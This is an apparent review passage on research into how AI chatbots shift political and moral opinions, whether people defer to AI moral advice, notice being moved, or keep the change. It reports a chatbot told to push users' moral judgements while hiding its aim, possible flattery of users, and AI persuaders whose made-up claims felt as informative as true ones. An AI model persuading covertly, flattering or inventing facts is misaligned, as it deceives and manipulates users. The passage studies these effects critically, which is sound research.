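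There may be truths about justice, and a model might be good at finding them. But nobody could confirm that it was by comparing its answers with ones that almost all experts accept, as they can for questions about the moon. Experiments on moral advice can likewise show whether people follow a model's advice, but not whether the advice is right.

### Group discussion in place of an answer key

*DeliberationBench*, by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, proposes a substitute for an answer key. It compares AI's influence on political opinions with the influence of a deliberative poll. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups with people who may disagree with them, question competing experts, and answer the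 survey again.

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt argue in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that an AI system should influence a person's views in roughly the way that taking part in such a poll would. People who disagree about taxes could all accept this standard, because it concerns how people change their minds and doesn't require anyone to say which view is right.

The researchers took their benchmark from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The polls covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting reform, and how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics from the polls and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and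 the rest talked to it about travel. Nobody told the models which side to take. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

The researchers compared the average change of opinion on each of 65 policy proposals after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two tended to go in the same direction, and the association was statistically significant for both the questions about American policy (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, but that group was only a third as large, so a weak association would have been harder to detect.

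Individual ratings on American policy moved by an average of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 10. This is the same share of the scale as the 9.4 points out of 100 in *Levers*, but the two figures aren't comparable. *Levers* counted only movement toward the model's assigned side, while this average includes movement in either direction, as well as ordinary drift.

The six models had similar effects. Their influence differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, and 12 tests would produce a result at least that strong by chance about 11% of the time. Kroner Dale and colleagues find the similarity encouraging. It suggests that no single company's model was shifting opinion in its own direction, but six models trained on much the same text could share a bias.

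The AI conversations and the polls clearly differed on one measure, whether opinions moved closer together. In the polls on American policy, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, but after the AI conversations it was practically unchanged. The overall spread of opinion shrank in the polls and grew slightly after the AI conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. *DeliberationBench* offers flattery as a possible explanation, since a model may agree with a user more readily than a political opponent would. The UNESCO and University College London findings make this more believable, but neither study tested it directly.

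### Whether the poll is the right standard

The comparison avoids both weaknesses of the debunking studies, since the questions have no agreed answers and the prompt chose no side. It relies instead on the assumption, which the researchers state openly, that people in deliberative polls change their minds mainly because of good influences, such as new information and reflection. Participants do learn facts about the issues, which gives the assumption some support. But groups can also defer to a confident speaker, and someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials. If the people who write those materials share an outlook with the people who wrote the models' training text, polls and chatbots will move people in the same direction whether or not that outlook is sound.

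Using an association as the measure has another weakness, because a model that moved everyone three times as far as the poll did, in the same directions, would match the poll just as well. So would a model that changed people's minds with bad arguments or by presenting only one side, as Kroner Dale and his co-authors acknowledge. They also acknowledge that a different random sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently, and that a model could sometimes influence people for the better by departing from the poll. For these reasons, they don't want developers to train models to match it. They treat a good match as mildly reassuring and a reversed association as a warning that someone should investigate.

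That modest use is easy to defend because the test could reveal a chatbot that consistently moved people toward its maker's interests and away from where informed discussion takes them, which the debunking studies could not. A match between the chatbot's effect and that of informed discussion is less informative than a mismatch. In the 2019 poll, 523 Americans considered tax and benefit proposals, including one to give every adult $1,000 a month. Their final ratings show what a group of citizens came to favour after hearing several sides. A chatbot that moves its users the same way is probably not tricking them, but if those 523 people were wrong about what is fair, its users would be wrong too.

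## Whether people weigh the reasons in AI moral advice or defer to it

Suppose you have agreed to sell your uncle a laptop for $200, then find that a stranger would pay $300, and you ask a chatbot what to do. A fact-checker can confirm both prices but can't tell you whether the promise matters more than the money. Since there is no way to mark the chatbot's answer right or wrong, it matters more whether you accept it because its reasons convince you or because you take its word.

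### The case against moral deference, and the reply

People routinely believe physicists without checking what they say. Landes and colleagues give the example of learning from a physicist that matter has more than four phases. It seems much odder to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so, even if the professor is nearly always right. Many philosophers conclude from this that moral deference is a mistake however reliable the adviser is.

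Philosophers who object to moral deference give different reasons. Alison Hills argues that it leaves people without moral understanding. On her view, someone who has only a professor's word that eating meat is wrong can't explain why it is wrong, and may have to go back and ask about eggs and leather. Robert Howell and Roger Crisp think that a virtuous person doesn't form moral beliefs by deferring. Shannon Brick considers deference inauthentic, and Iskra Fileva adds that people who defer stop contributing to their community's shared moral thinking.

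Landes and colleagues think deferring to a language model is even worse, because a model produces likely text and has no commitment to the truth. They think this doesn't matter to someone who judges the model's reasons independently. But judging those reasons isn't enough if the model has left out reasons against its advice.

Supporters of artificial moral advisers, AI systems meant to improve people's moral decisions, mostly reply by pointing to outcomes. If a system judges better than you do, following it will spare other people some harm, and someone who was promised a laptop is no worse off if the person who hands it over doesn't understand why promises matter. This is a good reply for a single decision that affects others. It is a weaker defence of deferring for years, because a person who never learns to judge can't notice when the adviser goes wrong. It also assumes that the system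 judges better, which nobody can confirm without known correct answers to check it against.

Some supporters of AI moral advice don't want people to defer to it at all. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers propose an assistant that questions its users as Socrates did, so that they work out their own view. This avoids most of the philosophers' objections, but only if people use the reasons a chatbot gives them.

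### Trolley cases

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early test, run within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The researchers asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They kept three answers of each kind and showed one to each participant, along with a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, you can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In the "bridge" version, you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger.

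The advice changed judgements in both versions, and in the bridge case it reversed the majority judgement. It had almost the same effect whether the researchers credited it to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

These participants read advice that came with an argument, so they could have been following either the argument or the recommendation. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, separated the two by deleting the argument from half the transcripts. They used only the bridge case and analysed answers from 1,269 people. The table gives the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

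| Source and content of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 study: ChatGPT, with argument | 63% | 25% |
| 2023 study: moral advisor, with argument | 72% | 17% |
| Follow-up: ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| Follow-up: ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Follow-up: moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Follow-up: moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |

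A bare recommendation swayed people at least as much as one with reasons. Krügel and his co-authors suggest that people find dilemmas unpleasant and welcome any advice that gets them out of one. The published version, *Justification optional* (2026), is more cautious and says only that advice "might" offer such a way out.

Krügel and colleagues also think that people find reasons for their choice afterwards. Participants who followed the advice rated the same text as more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT, but rated ChatGPT as having less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues infer that participants compensated for the adviser's low standing by rating its advice as more plausible. But people in May 2023 may have expected little from a chatbot and been pleasantly surprised, which would produce the same ratings.

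Both studies kept only participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was, which in the 2023 study meant 767 of 1,851. People who ignored the advice may have been more likely to forget it, so this rule could have left a sample that was unusually easy to influence. Neither study included a group that received no advice, so the percentages give the gap between the two kinds of advice but not how much each contributed to it.

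Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, did record a judgement before any advice. They asked 130 people in Japan about both trolley cases, then showed each person a ChatGPT argument against their answer. Before the argument, 27% thought it appropriate to push the stranger. That is close to the figures in the earlier studies for people whom ChatGPT advised not to push, which suggests that most of the effect in those studies came from the advice to push, though the samples came from different countries.

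After reading the opposing argument, 32% of Tamura's participants reversed their judgement in the switch case and 37% in the bridge case. Some might have reversed without it, since a person at "somewhat appropriate" needed to move only one step on a six-point scale and the study had no control group that read no argument. General trust in AI didn't predict who reversed, although it should have if people were deferring to the AI. People who found the decision hard were more likely to reverse. That fits the idea that advice offers an escape from a hard decision, but people who are torn also have good reason to be swayed by a new argument.

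If recommendations without reasons do sway people, a company could shift many users' moral judgements through a software update, without giving them any new argument. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on these cases, the two best-known dilemmas, already became more utilitarian between one version and the next, meaning more favourable to sacrificing one person for several.

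### Everyday dilemmas

Landes and colleagues used ordinary conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others, including the one about the uncle and the laptop, rather than trolley dilemmas that few people will ever face. They had GPT-4o write four sentences of advice for each side. The selfish advice mentioned what an extra $100 could buy and predicted that the uncle would understand. The altruistic advice was about trust and keeping one's word.

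In their first study, 189 people in Britain read advice on six dilemmas and marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. Some read that the advice came from ChatGPT, others that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Answers differed by about 13 points depending on which side the advice took. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the researchers detected no difference in how much the two influenced people's answers.

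The estimated gap between the advisers was about 2 points, but the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so one label could have been much more persuasive than the other without the study detecting it. Other research makes a large gap less likely, including the trolley studies and a four-study dissertation in which Wolff found no meaningful difference between AI and human moral advisers.

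In the second study, 490 people rated a dilemma, then tried out "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o prompted to be either very useful or useless. The useless version told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and keep at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated its advice about 71 points lower than the useful version's on a 100-point scale. Everyone then saw the same sensible advice on the original dilemma, supposedly from the AdviceAI they had been using, and rated the dilemma again.

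The adviser's bad track record made no detectable difference, and the evidence for this finding is much stronger. With the good adviser, selfish and altruistic advice pushed people about 24 points apart. With the bad one, the gap was slightly larger, and the margin of error allows for a reduction of at most about 5 points. People who had just read about the potted plants were still willing to judge the next piece of advice on its merits, or at least on how good it seemed.

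The third study tested this by varying the reasons. All 663 participants used the good AdviceAI and then received selfish advice in one of three forms. One group read the original reasons. Another read a bare recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, to keep the length similar. A third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

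The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option. The original reasons did not move them significantly further. The absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way, toward the altruistic option.

### Testing the deference explanation

Landes and colleagues conclude that their participants deferred, because a recommendation persuaded them about as well without reasons as with reasons. They add that the deference wasn't blind, because participants stopped deferring when the reasons were absurd. In their account, people check whether advice "seems good enough" and go along with it if nothing looks badly wrong. The researchers compare this to running code from a chatbot after a quick look for obvious mistakes.

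The idea that people quickly check each answer explains both why the useless AdviceAI kept its influence and why removing the reasons did not matter. The AdviceAI should have lost its influence if people were deferring to an adviser they trusted, and removing the reasons should have mattered if people were weighing them.

However, the evidence that reasons add nothing is less firm than it sounds. Together, the people who read good reasons and those who read none moved 8.4 points on average. The second group moved about 7, so the first must have moved about 10. The margin of error on that 3-point gap is roughly 4 points either way, so good reasons may have added nothing or doubled the effect. The study also had no group that answered twice without getting advice, so some of the 7 points may be ordinary drift from a fairly altruistic starting point.

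The laptop dilemma is also a poor test of whether people respond to reasons, because it already gives the main reasons on both sides: selling to the stranger brings in another $100 but breaks a promise. The selfish advice added little to this, and the "no reasons" version repeated the better offer in its restatement. A person who read "sell it for more" might look at the $100 again and decide that it matters more than they had thought, which would be weighing a reason even though the chatbot didn't supply it.

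This may be why the result differs from *Just the Facts*, where forbidding the model to use evidence and reasoning cut its effect by about two thirds. A conspiracy believer may never have heard why a particular building fell as it did, whereas most adults have already heard that promises matter. An experiment would be a fairer comparison if its moral advice included a relevant consideration that people hadn't thought of.

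The backfire from absurd reasons also has more than one possible explanation. People who expect an adviser to give its best reasons first could sensibly infer from talk of sentient laptops that the case for selling is weak, which would mean they were treating the reasons as evidence. Others may have moved away from the recommendation to penalize a system they believed they were helping to test. The researchers had not predicted the backfire before collecting the data, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies much on it.

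One experiment suggests the opposite. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had 165 people in Russia judge moral dilemmas. Some judged alone. Others joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same unpopular answer, four of them before the participant's turn. The rest heard a supposed AI give that answer in a robotic voice before they replied, and for some of them it added a sentence or two of philosophical justification. The AI had a much larger effect when it gave reasons than when it didn't (0.80 standard deviations), and with reasons its effect was about the same as the actors'.

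This result would be a serious problem for the deference account if the measurement were clearer. Venerina and colleagues measured how far answers lay from a baseline set by people who had judged alone, and counted a smaller distance as more conformity. A smaller distance from uninfluenced answers would normally mean less conformity, so either the description of the measure or its interpretation seems to be wrong. Another result doesn't depend on this measure. In the group with actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from what participants wrote privately, compared with under 3% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. This suggests that participants weren't just agreeing with the AI out of politeness, whatever effect it had on their judgements.

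"Good enough" deference is therefore a reasonable explanation of how people treat advice on familiar dilemmas, but the experiments haven't shown that moral reasons have no effect.

### A chatbot that argued against whatever people thought

Krügel, Landes and their colleagues randomly assigned the advice each person read. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead had a chatbot oppose each person's initial view. They recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After rating an act, each participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes.

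In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act. If the participant had rated the act above 5, the chatbot was instructed to lower the rating by citing mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person involved. If the rating was below 5, it was instructed to increase the rating by citing considerations such as foreseeable harm. It was also instructed never to reveal its aim, and participants apparently didn't notice that aim. In the other four rounds, a neutral chatbot talked about topics such as cats and dogs. Of the 53 participants, 47 rated the acts again two weeks later.

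| Rounds | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Judgements moved in both directions, and by more than a point toward strictness. The sample is small, especially for strictness, because only 26 of the people who returned had rated any act low enough for the chatbot to push the rating up. Participants also initially changed how severely they would punish the wrongdoer, but the overall difference from the neutral rounds had disappeared two weeks later. The researchers therefore overstate the result when they call it a change in "core moral values".

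Regression to the mean is a more serious concern here than in most of these experiments, because the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where unusually high and low ratings tend to drift anyway. The table doesn't show this drift in the neutral rounds because they mix high and low first ratings, whose movements cancel out.

Teng and colleagues recognised this and split the neutral rounds into those with first ratings above and below 5. The chatbot still had an effect immediately after the conversation when its rounds were compared with these matched rounds, although the result for leniency was only just significant (p = 0.045). This is reasonable evidence that the conversations changed people's ratings in the short term.

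The evidence at two weeks is much weaker. By then, ratings in the neutral rounds that had started above 5 had fallen significantly without any persuasion, while ratings in the leniency rounds had hardly changed since the conversation. Teng and colleagues take the steady ratings as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But if only the neutral ratings fell, the gap between the two narrowed, and some of the leniency at two weeks would have appeared without persuasion. They don't report the most useful comparison, which is between the total change over two weeks in the persuaded rounds and in the matched neutral ones.

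They also claim that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, citing larger standardised effect sizes at the follow-up, but their own tests don't support this. The ratings after the chat and two weeks later did not differ significantly for strictness (p > 0.999) or for leniency (p = 0.69 among all 47 people). Between the chat and the follow-up, the average rating fell by another 0.17 points in the leniency rounds and by the same amount in the neutral rounds.

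### Meat, prejudice and digital minds

Other researchers have tried to move moral attitudes in one chosen direction. Their studies are less useful for detecting deference, but some measured both a moral view and the factual beliefs behind it.

Karakaş and Jaeger (2025), in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, had 101 people talk to ChatGPT about eating meat. Afterwards, participants were less committed to eating meat and less convinced that it is necessary and natural, but just as convinced that it is normal and nice. This pattern looks more like a response to reasons than general compliance, because a chatbot can give people new information about whether they need meat, but they already know whether they enjoy it. However, the study had no control group and compared people only with their own earlier answers.

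In a similar experiment with about 400 Americans, GPT-4o argued that harming a digital human, a hypothetical computer simulation of a person, would be as bad as harming a biological human. Average agreement rose from 44 to 57 on a 100-point scale, and belief that digital humans could suffer rose by 10 points. When GPT-4o made the same case for chimpanzees, agreement rose only from 84 to 88, but it had little room to increase. Participants saw their earlier answers and were told to change them if their view had changed, which may have encouraged some to change their answers just to comply.

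*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial on support for transgender rights. The researchers randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to either no conversation or about six exchanges with GPT-4o, which tailored its appeals to each person's moral values. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure and the method of analysis. A week later, willingness to act, for example by signing a petition, had mostly returned to its earlier level. Agreement with statements about equal rights had hardly fallen in the adjusted estimates, but more than half the participants had dropped out, and the effect was no longer statistically significant.

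Many readers will agree with Crabtree and colleagues that less prejudice is an improvement, but their experiment can't support that judgement, because a model given the opposite prompt might have made people more prejudiced.

### Moral persuasion and moral truth

In the trolley studies, people's judgments about whether to push the stranger depended heavily on which transcript they were randomly assigned. If the question has a right answer, advice that can persuade one group that pushing is right and another that it is wrong moves at least one group away from that answer. Finding such advice persuasive is therefore very weak evidence that it is correct, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

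This doesn't show that there is no moral truth. GPT-4o also shifted people's beliefs about chemtrails in both directions, even though there is certainly a fact about what aircraft release.

Teng's results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Someone who rated the manager's favouritism 8 heard about family pressure, while someone who rated it 3 heard about harm to other staff. Their ratings ended up closer together, and both may have improved their view by considering something they had neglected. The studies by Krügel and Landes are better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to be pushed one way or the other, regardless of their initial view.

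The sizes of the shifts don't show which side is right either. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, people changed their ratings by an average of 22 points after reading selfish advice and 15 after reading altruistic advice. But most people started on the altruistic side, so they had more room to move towards selfishness.

A person who wants a better reason to accept a moral argument than finding it persuasive can still test the reasons it gives. Some moral arguments rest on facts that others can check, such as whether people need meat to stay healthy. A person can test other arguments by applying the same principle to a different case. For example, if "your uncle will understand" is a good enough reason for you to break a promise to him, then expecting you to understand should be a good enough reason for him to break one to you.

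## Whether people notice how far AI has moved them, and whether the change lasts

Knowing how far an AI's argument has already moved you helps you decide how much weight the argument deserves. Researchers measure the change by comparing people's ratings from before and after the conversation. Outside an experiment, people have only their own impression of how far they moved. Neither the ratings nor the impression shows whether the new opinion will last or whether the person will act on it.

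Suppose a chatbot argues for a housing policy and a listener's support goes from 50 to 62. The listener may not notice the change, because the new opinion already seems like their own. They may have typed 62 out of politeness while still thinking 50. They may be back at 50 by next year. They may never do anything about the policy, while a neighbour who already supported it writes to their MP after having the same conversation.

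People can also feel a change that their ratings don't show. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, had 695 American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three language models. Many Biden supporters reported that the conversation had strengthened their view, but they had already put their preference for him at 100%, so their ratings couldn't rise.

### Asking people how far they moved

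*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) offers the most direct comparison between how much people thought an AI had influenced them and how much their ratings changed. The 304 American participants rated factual claims or statements of opinion on a 100-point scale. After reading a short AI message about each one, they rated it again and also rated the AI's influence on them from 0 to 100. The researchers varied the tone of the messages from hedged to very confident.

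| Type of message | Measured shift toward the AI (points) | Felt influence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| About factual claims | 15.4 | 66.6 |
| About opinions | 10.9 | 54.5 |
| Hedged tone | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| Neutral tone | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| Very confident tone | 13.2 | 61.9 |

The two columns use different units, so a felt influence of 66.6 doesn't mean that people overestimated a shift of 15.4. But felt influence was higher where measured shifts were larger, which suggests that people have some sense of when an AI is moving them. Outside the experiment, people rarely see how far they have moved, but participants could see it just before rating the AI's influence, because the scale displayed their first answer while they gave their second.

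In one respect, people's ratings of how much the AI had influenced them were a poor guide to how far they had moved. They moved about 25 points further toward the AI when they thought it disagreed with them than when they thought it agreed. This is expected, since people who already agree have less room to move. But their ratings of its influence differed by only about 4 points. People seem to count being confirmed in a view as being influenced, so someone who completely reverses their view can report the same influence as someone whose view doesn't change.

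People may also feel more influenced by sources they think well of. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes participants who worked with an accurate algorithm, a biased one and a noisy one. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, whose influence they rated about as low as the noisy one's. But the biased algorithm increased their bias as much as the accurate one increased their accuracy. The participants were making simple judgements, not discussing politics, but the pattern is worrying because people most need to notice influence when it comes from a biased source.

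In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants noticed that a chatbot's opinion had moved toward their own, but they greatly underestimated that change too.

AI can also change people's opinions when it is only helping them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A writing assistant that favoured one side changed what they wrote and what they thought afterwards. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two later experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Those who received one-sided suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, or about an eighth of the scale's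 range. People who accepted none of the suggestions also moved towards the AI's position.

About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". This is good evidence that they didn't see the suggestions as one-sided, but it doesn't show that they failed to notice their own change of mind, because people who had just been persuaded by the suggestions would naturally find them more reasonable. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the researchers in the second experiment recorded people's views weeks before the writing task. Few participants would have remembered their exact answers by then, so they had little to compare their new opinions with.

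### Knowing that a chatbot wants to persuade you

Teng and colleagues concluded that participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence on their moral judgements. Their evidence is that participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likeable and convincing.

These ratings are weak evidence of unawareness, because participants were rating the chatbot, not how far their own minds had changed. Teng and colleagues don't report asking them whether their judgement had changed. A person could know that a chatbot was trying to soften their view of a manager's favouritism and still find it no more convincing than one that talked about cats. People's opinion of a message is also an imperfect guide to its effect on them. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* cites earlier research in which the two often went together, but making people think better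 of a message did not necessarily change their attitudes. And with only 53 participants, the lack of a significant difference in ratings doesn't establish that the ratings were equal.

People can also recognise an attempt to persuade them and be persuaded anyway. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Those who received no disclosure about the chatbot moved 12.6 points toward its position, although at least 98% of them knew they were talking to an AI. Participants across all groups leaned toward agreeing that it had been trying to influence them, with an average of 4.87 on a seven-point scale. Suspicion was therefore common in a sample that the chatbot persuaded, but this average doesn't show whether the people who noticed the attempt were the ones who moved.

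People's memory of the conversation was also unreliable. Nearly 30% of those who received no disclosure later remembered seeing a label that identified the content as AI-generated.

### Missing the false claims

People might not need to notice every change of mind if they could tell when a persuader was making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether people can tell in the study that compared AI with debaters and canvassers. After each conversation, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and the researchers compared these ratings with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

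People who heard mostly false claims were barely more likely to suspect lying than people who heard mostly true ones. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it shows that the two measures share about a quarter of one percent of their variation.

Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot. That makes sense, since an invented statistic seems as new, specific and relevant to a reader as a real one. Readers therefore can't use the feeling of having learned something to tell whether a claim is accurate.

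The correlation may be weak partly because of the question participants were asked. A persuader can be wrong without lying, and participants may have been reluctant to accuse a polite stranger of lying. Errors in the automated fact-checking would also weaken the correlation. But neither problem explains why false claims made people feel just as informed as true ones did.

People's accounts of how they were persuaded deserve similar caution. In the charity experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to use facts about what each donation would achieve. Participants then answered questions about seven ways the conversation might have persuaded them, and they rated the AI above the professional canvassers on all seven. The largest gap, 15 points on a 100-point scale, was on whether the conversation had helped them form a concrete plan to act. The gap on facts about impact was 10 points.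 Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the uniformly higher ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Someone who feels convinced may rate the persuader highly on every question.

### Answers meant to please the researcher

Some of the change measured in these experiments may come from participants trying to be helpful. They can usually guess that researchers who arrange a persuasive conversation hope to find persuasion, and some may change their ratings without changing their minds. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It would make AI look more persuasive than it is, and these participants would be right if they denied having been moved.

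People may answer differently when they know researchers are watching, and a comparison group removes only part of this problem. Potter and colleagues used one partly for this reason, having 240 people write about their political opinions without talking to an AI. Support for Biden rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points more among those who talked with one of the models. Both groups knew they were in a study, so that alone can't explain the difference. But people who had just heard an AI describe Biden favourably had a better idea of which answer might please the researchers. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, which at least made the study's purpose harder to guess.

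In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably increase the effect. This is somewhat reassuring, because the announcement should have increased it if many people were trying to please the researchers, unless it also put others on their guard and the two reactions cancelled out.

Hackenburg and colleagues add that an effect still present months later is hard to explain as politeness, since people no longer remember what they were supposed to say. This is a good argument that the lasting part of the effect is real persuasion, but the part that disappears could have been either real persuasion that faded or agreement that was never sincere. Demand effects also don't easily explain why AI was more persuasive than humans, because participants didn't know which they were talking to and both openly argued for the same policies.

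### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone who had taken part in the expert study. On the policy questions, 2,782 people, about 69% of the original participants, rated their views again. Their conversations had taken place five to ten months earlier, with a median of ten.

| Persuader | Effect just after the conversation (points) | Effect at the follow-up (points) | Plausible range at the follow-up |
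|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of AI's effect remained at the follow-up. The human effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, although a quarter of it could have remained, given the range of the estimate. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger, a statistically significant difference. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up. People returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human, so selective dropout is unlikely to explain the difference.

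The effect on giving faded too. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, participants received another £1 and could again donate some of it. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. Faster fading would be expected if the AI's long, rapid messages had persuaded people without giving them time to think. But both effects mostly disappeared, so the comparison is weak evidence of how carefully people had been thinking.

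These results seem to conflict with the 2024 conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues, who found no significant return to the old belief after two months. The length of the follow-up could explain most of the difference. If AI's effect on policy views shrank by the same proportion every month, it halved about every 3.6 months, and roughly 68% of it remained after two months. At that rate, the original 16.8-point effect on conspiracy belief would have fallen to about 11.5 points, close to the researchers' own cautious estimate of 12.7.

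That calculation rests on a guess about how the effect declines. People usually forget fastest at first, and if opinions fade in the same way, much less than 68% of the policy effect would have remained after two months. The conspiracy result would then be unusually durable. Nobody has reported measurements of conspiracy beliefs after ten months, or of policy views in the expert study after two months.

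Whether the change lasts may also depend on the topic. People who change their minds about a British policy will keep hearing good arguments against their new view from politicians, newspapers and friends. Someone who learns why a building fell on 9/11 may never hear a serious reply, unless they spend time among people who believe the conspiracy theory. If the correction was true, later information will also tend to support it.

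Participants also started from different positions. Those in the conspiracy study had written down their reasons for believing a theory, and the model argued against those reasons. A believer who stops trusting a piece of evidence loses some support for the belief and may not find a replacement. People in the policy study mostly acquired many new reasons for a position, and would have forgotten most of them by the following year. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has compared removing an old reason with adding a new one.

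A smaller study, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), covers the months in between. GPT-3.5 argued to participants for about four minutes that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. Their support rose by about 0.6 points on a nine-point scale. Among those who returned after 18 weeks, support was 0.3 points above its starting level.

After one week, support was significantly higher among people who had talked with the chatbot than in the control group, who had only written down their own opinions. The difference was no longer significant after seven or eighteen weeks. By then the sample had shrunk from 632 people to 350, so the data can't show whether about half the effect remained or none of it did. Sheen describes the change as lasting because the chatbot group's support was still significantly higher than before, but the comparison with the control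 group is more useful.

In a second experiment, Sheen asked people a week later what they remembered of the conversation. Those with a more vivid memory of it had moved slightly more (r = 0.12), but how accurately people remembered an argument was unrelated to how far they had moved (r = −0.01). People can evidently keep an opinion after forgetting the argument for it, and then they can't reconsider that argument or recognise that it was wrong. Sheen also asked participants to recall how they had rated the idea before and after the conversation. Comparing those answers with their real ratings would have directly tested whether they knew how far they had moved, but the thesis doesn't report the comparison.

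### Signing a petition

Most of the experiments measure opinions, but campaigns usually want people to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant talked for about seven minutes with a model that either tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or discussed something neutral.

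Participants could then sign the petition on a separate website. They had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind it, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also donated 8 pence more to the organisation. Signing is a small commitment, but it is harder to dismiss as politeness than a higher rating, because signers give the campaign their real name and a way to contact them.

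The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

These correlations rest on too few data points to be conclusive. With 15 data points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55, and with eight the range is wider. The eight strategies also increased signatures by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which left little variation to correlate with anything. And because the correlations compare versions of the AI, not individuals, people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to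 sign.

The prompt that told models to give information about the issue provides firmer evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but did not get more signatures than they did. In the second, it was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting people to sign. The most effective strategy let the model combine all the others, including asking for small commitments first and helping people plan exactly what they would do.

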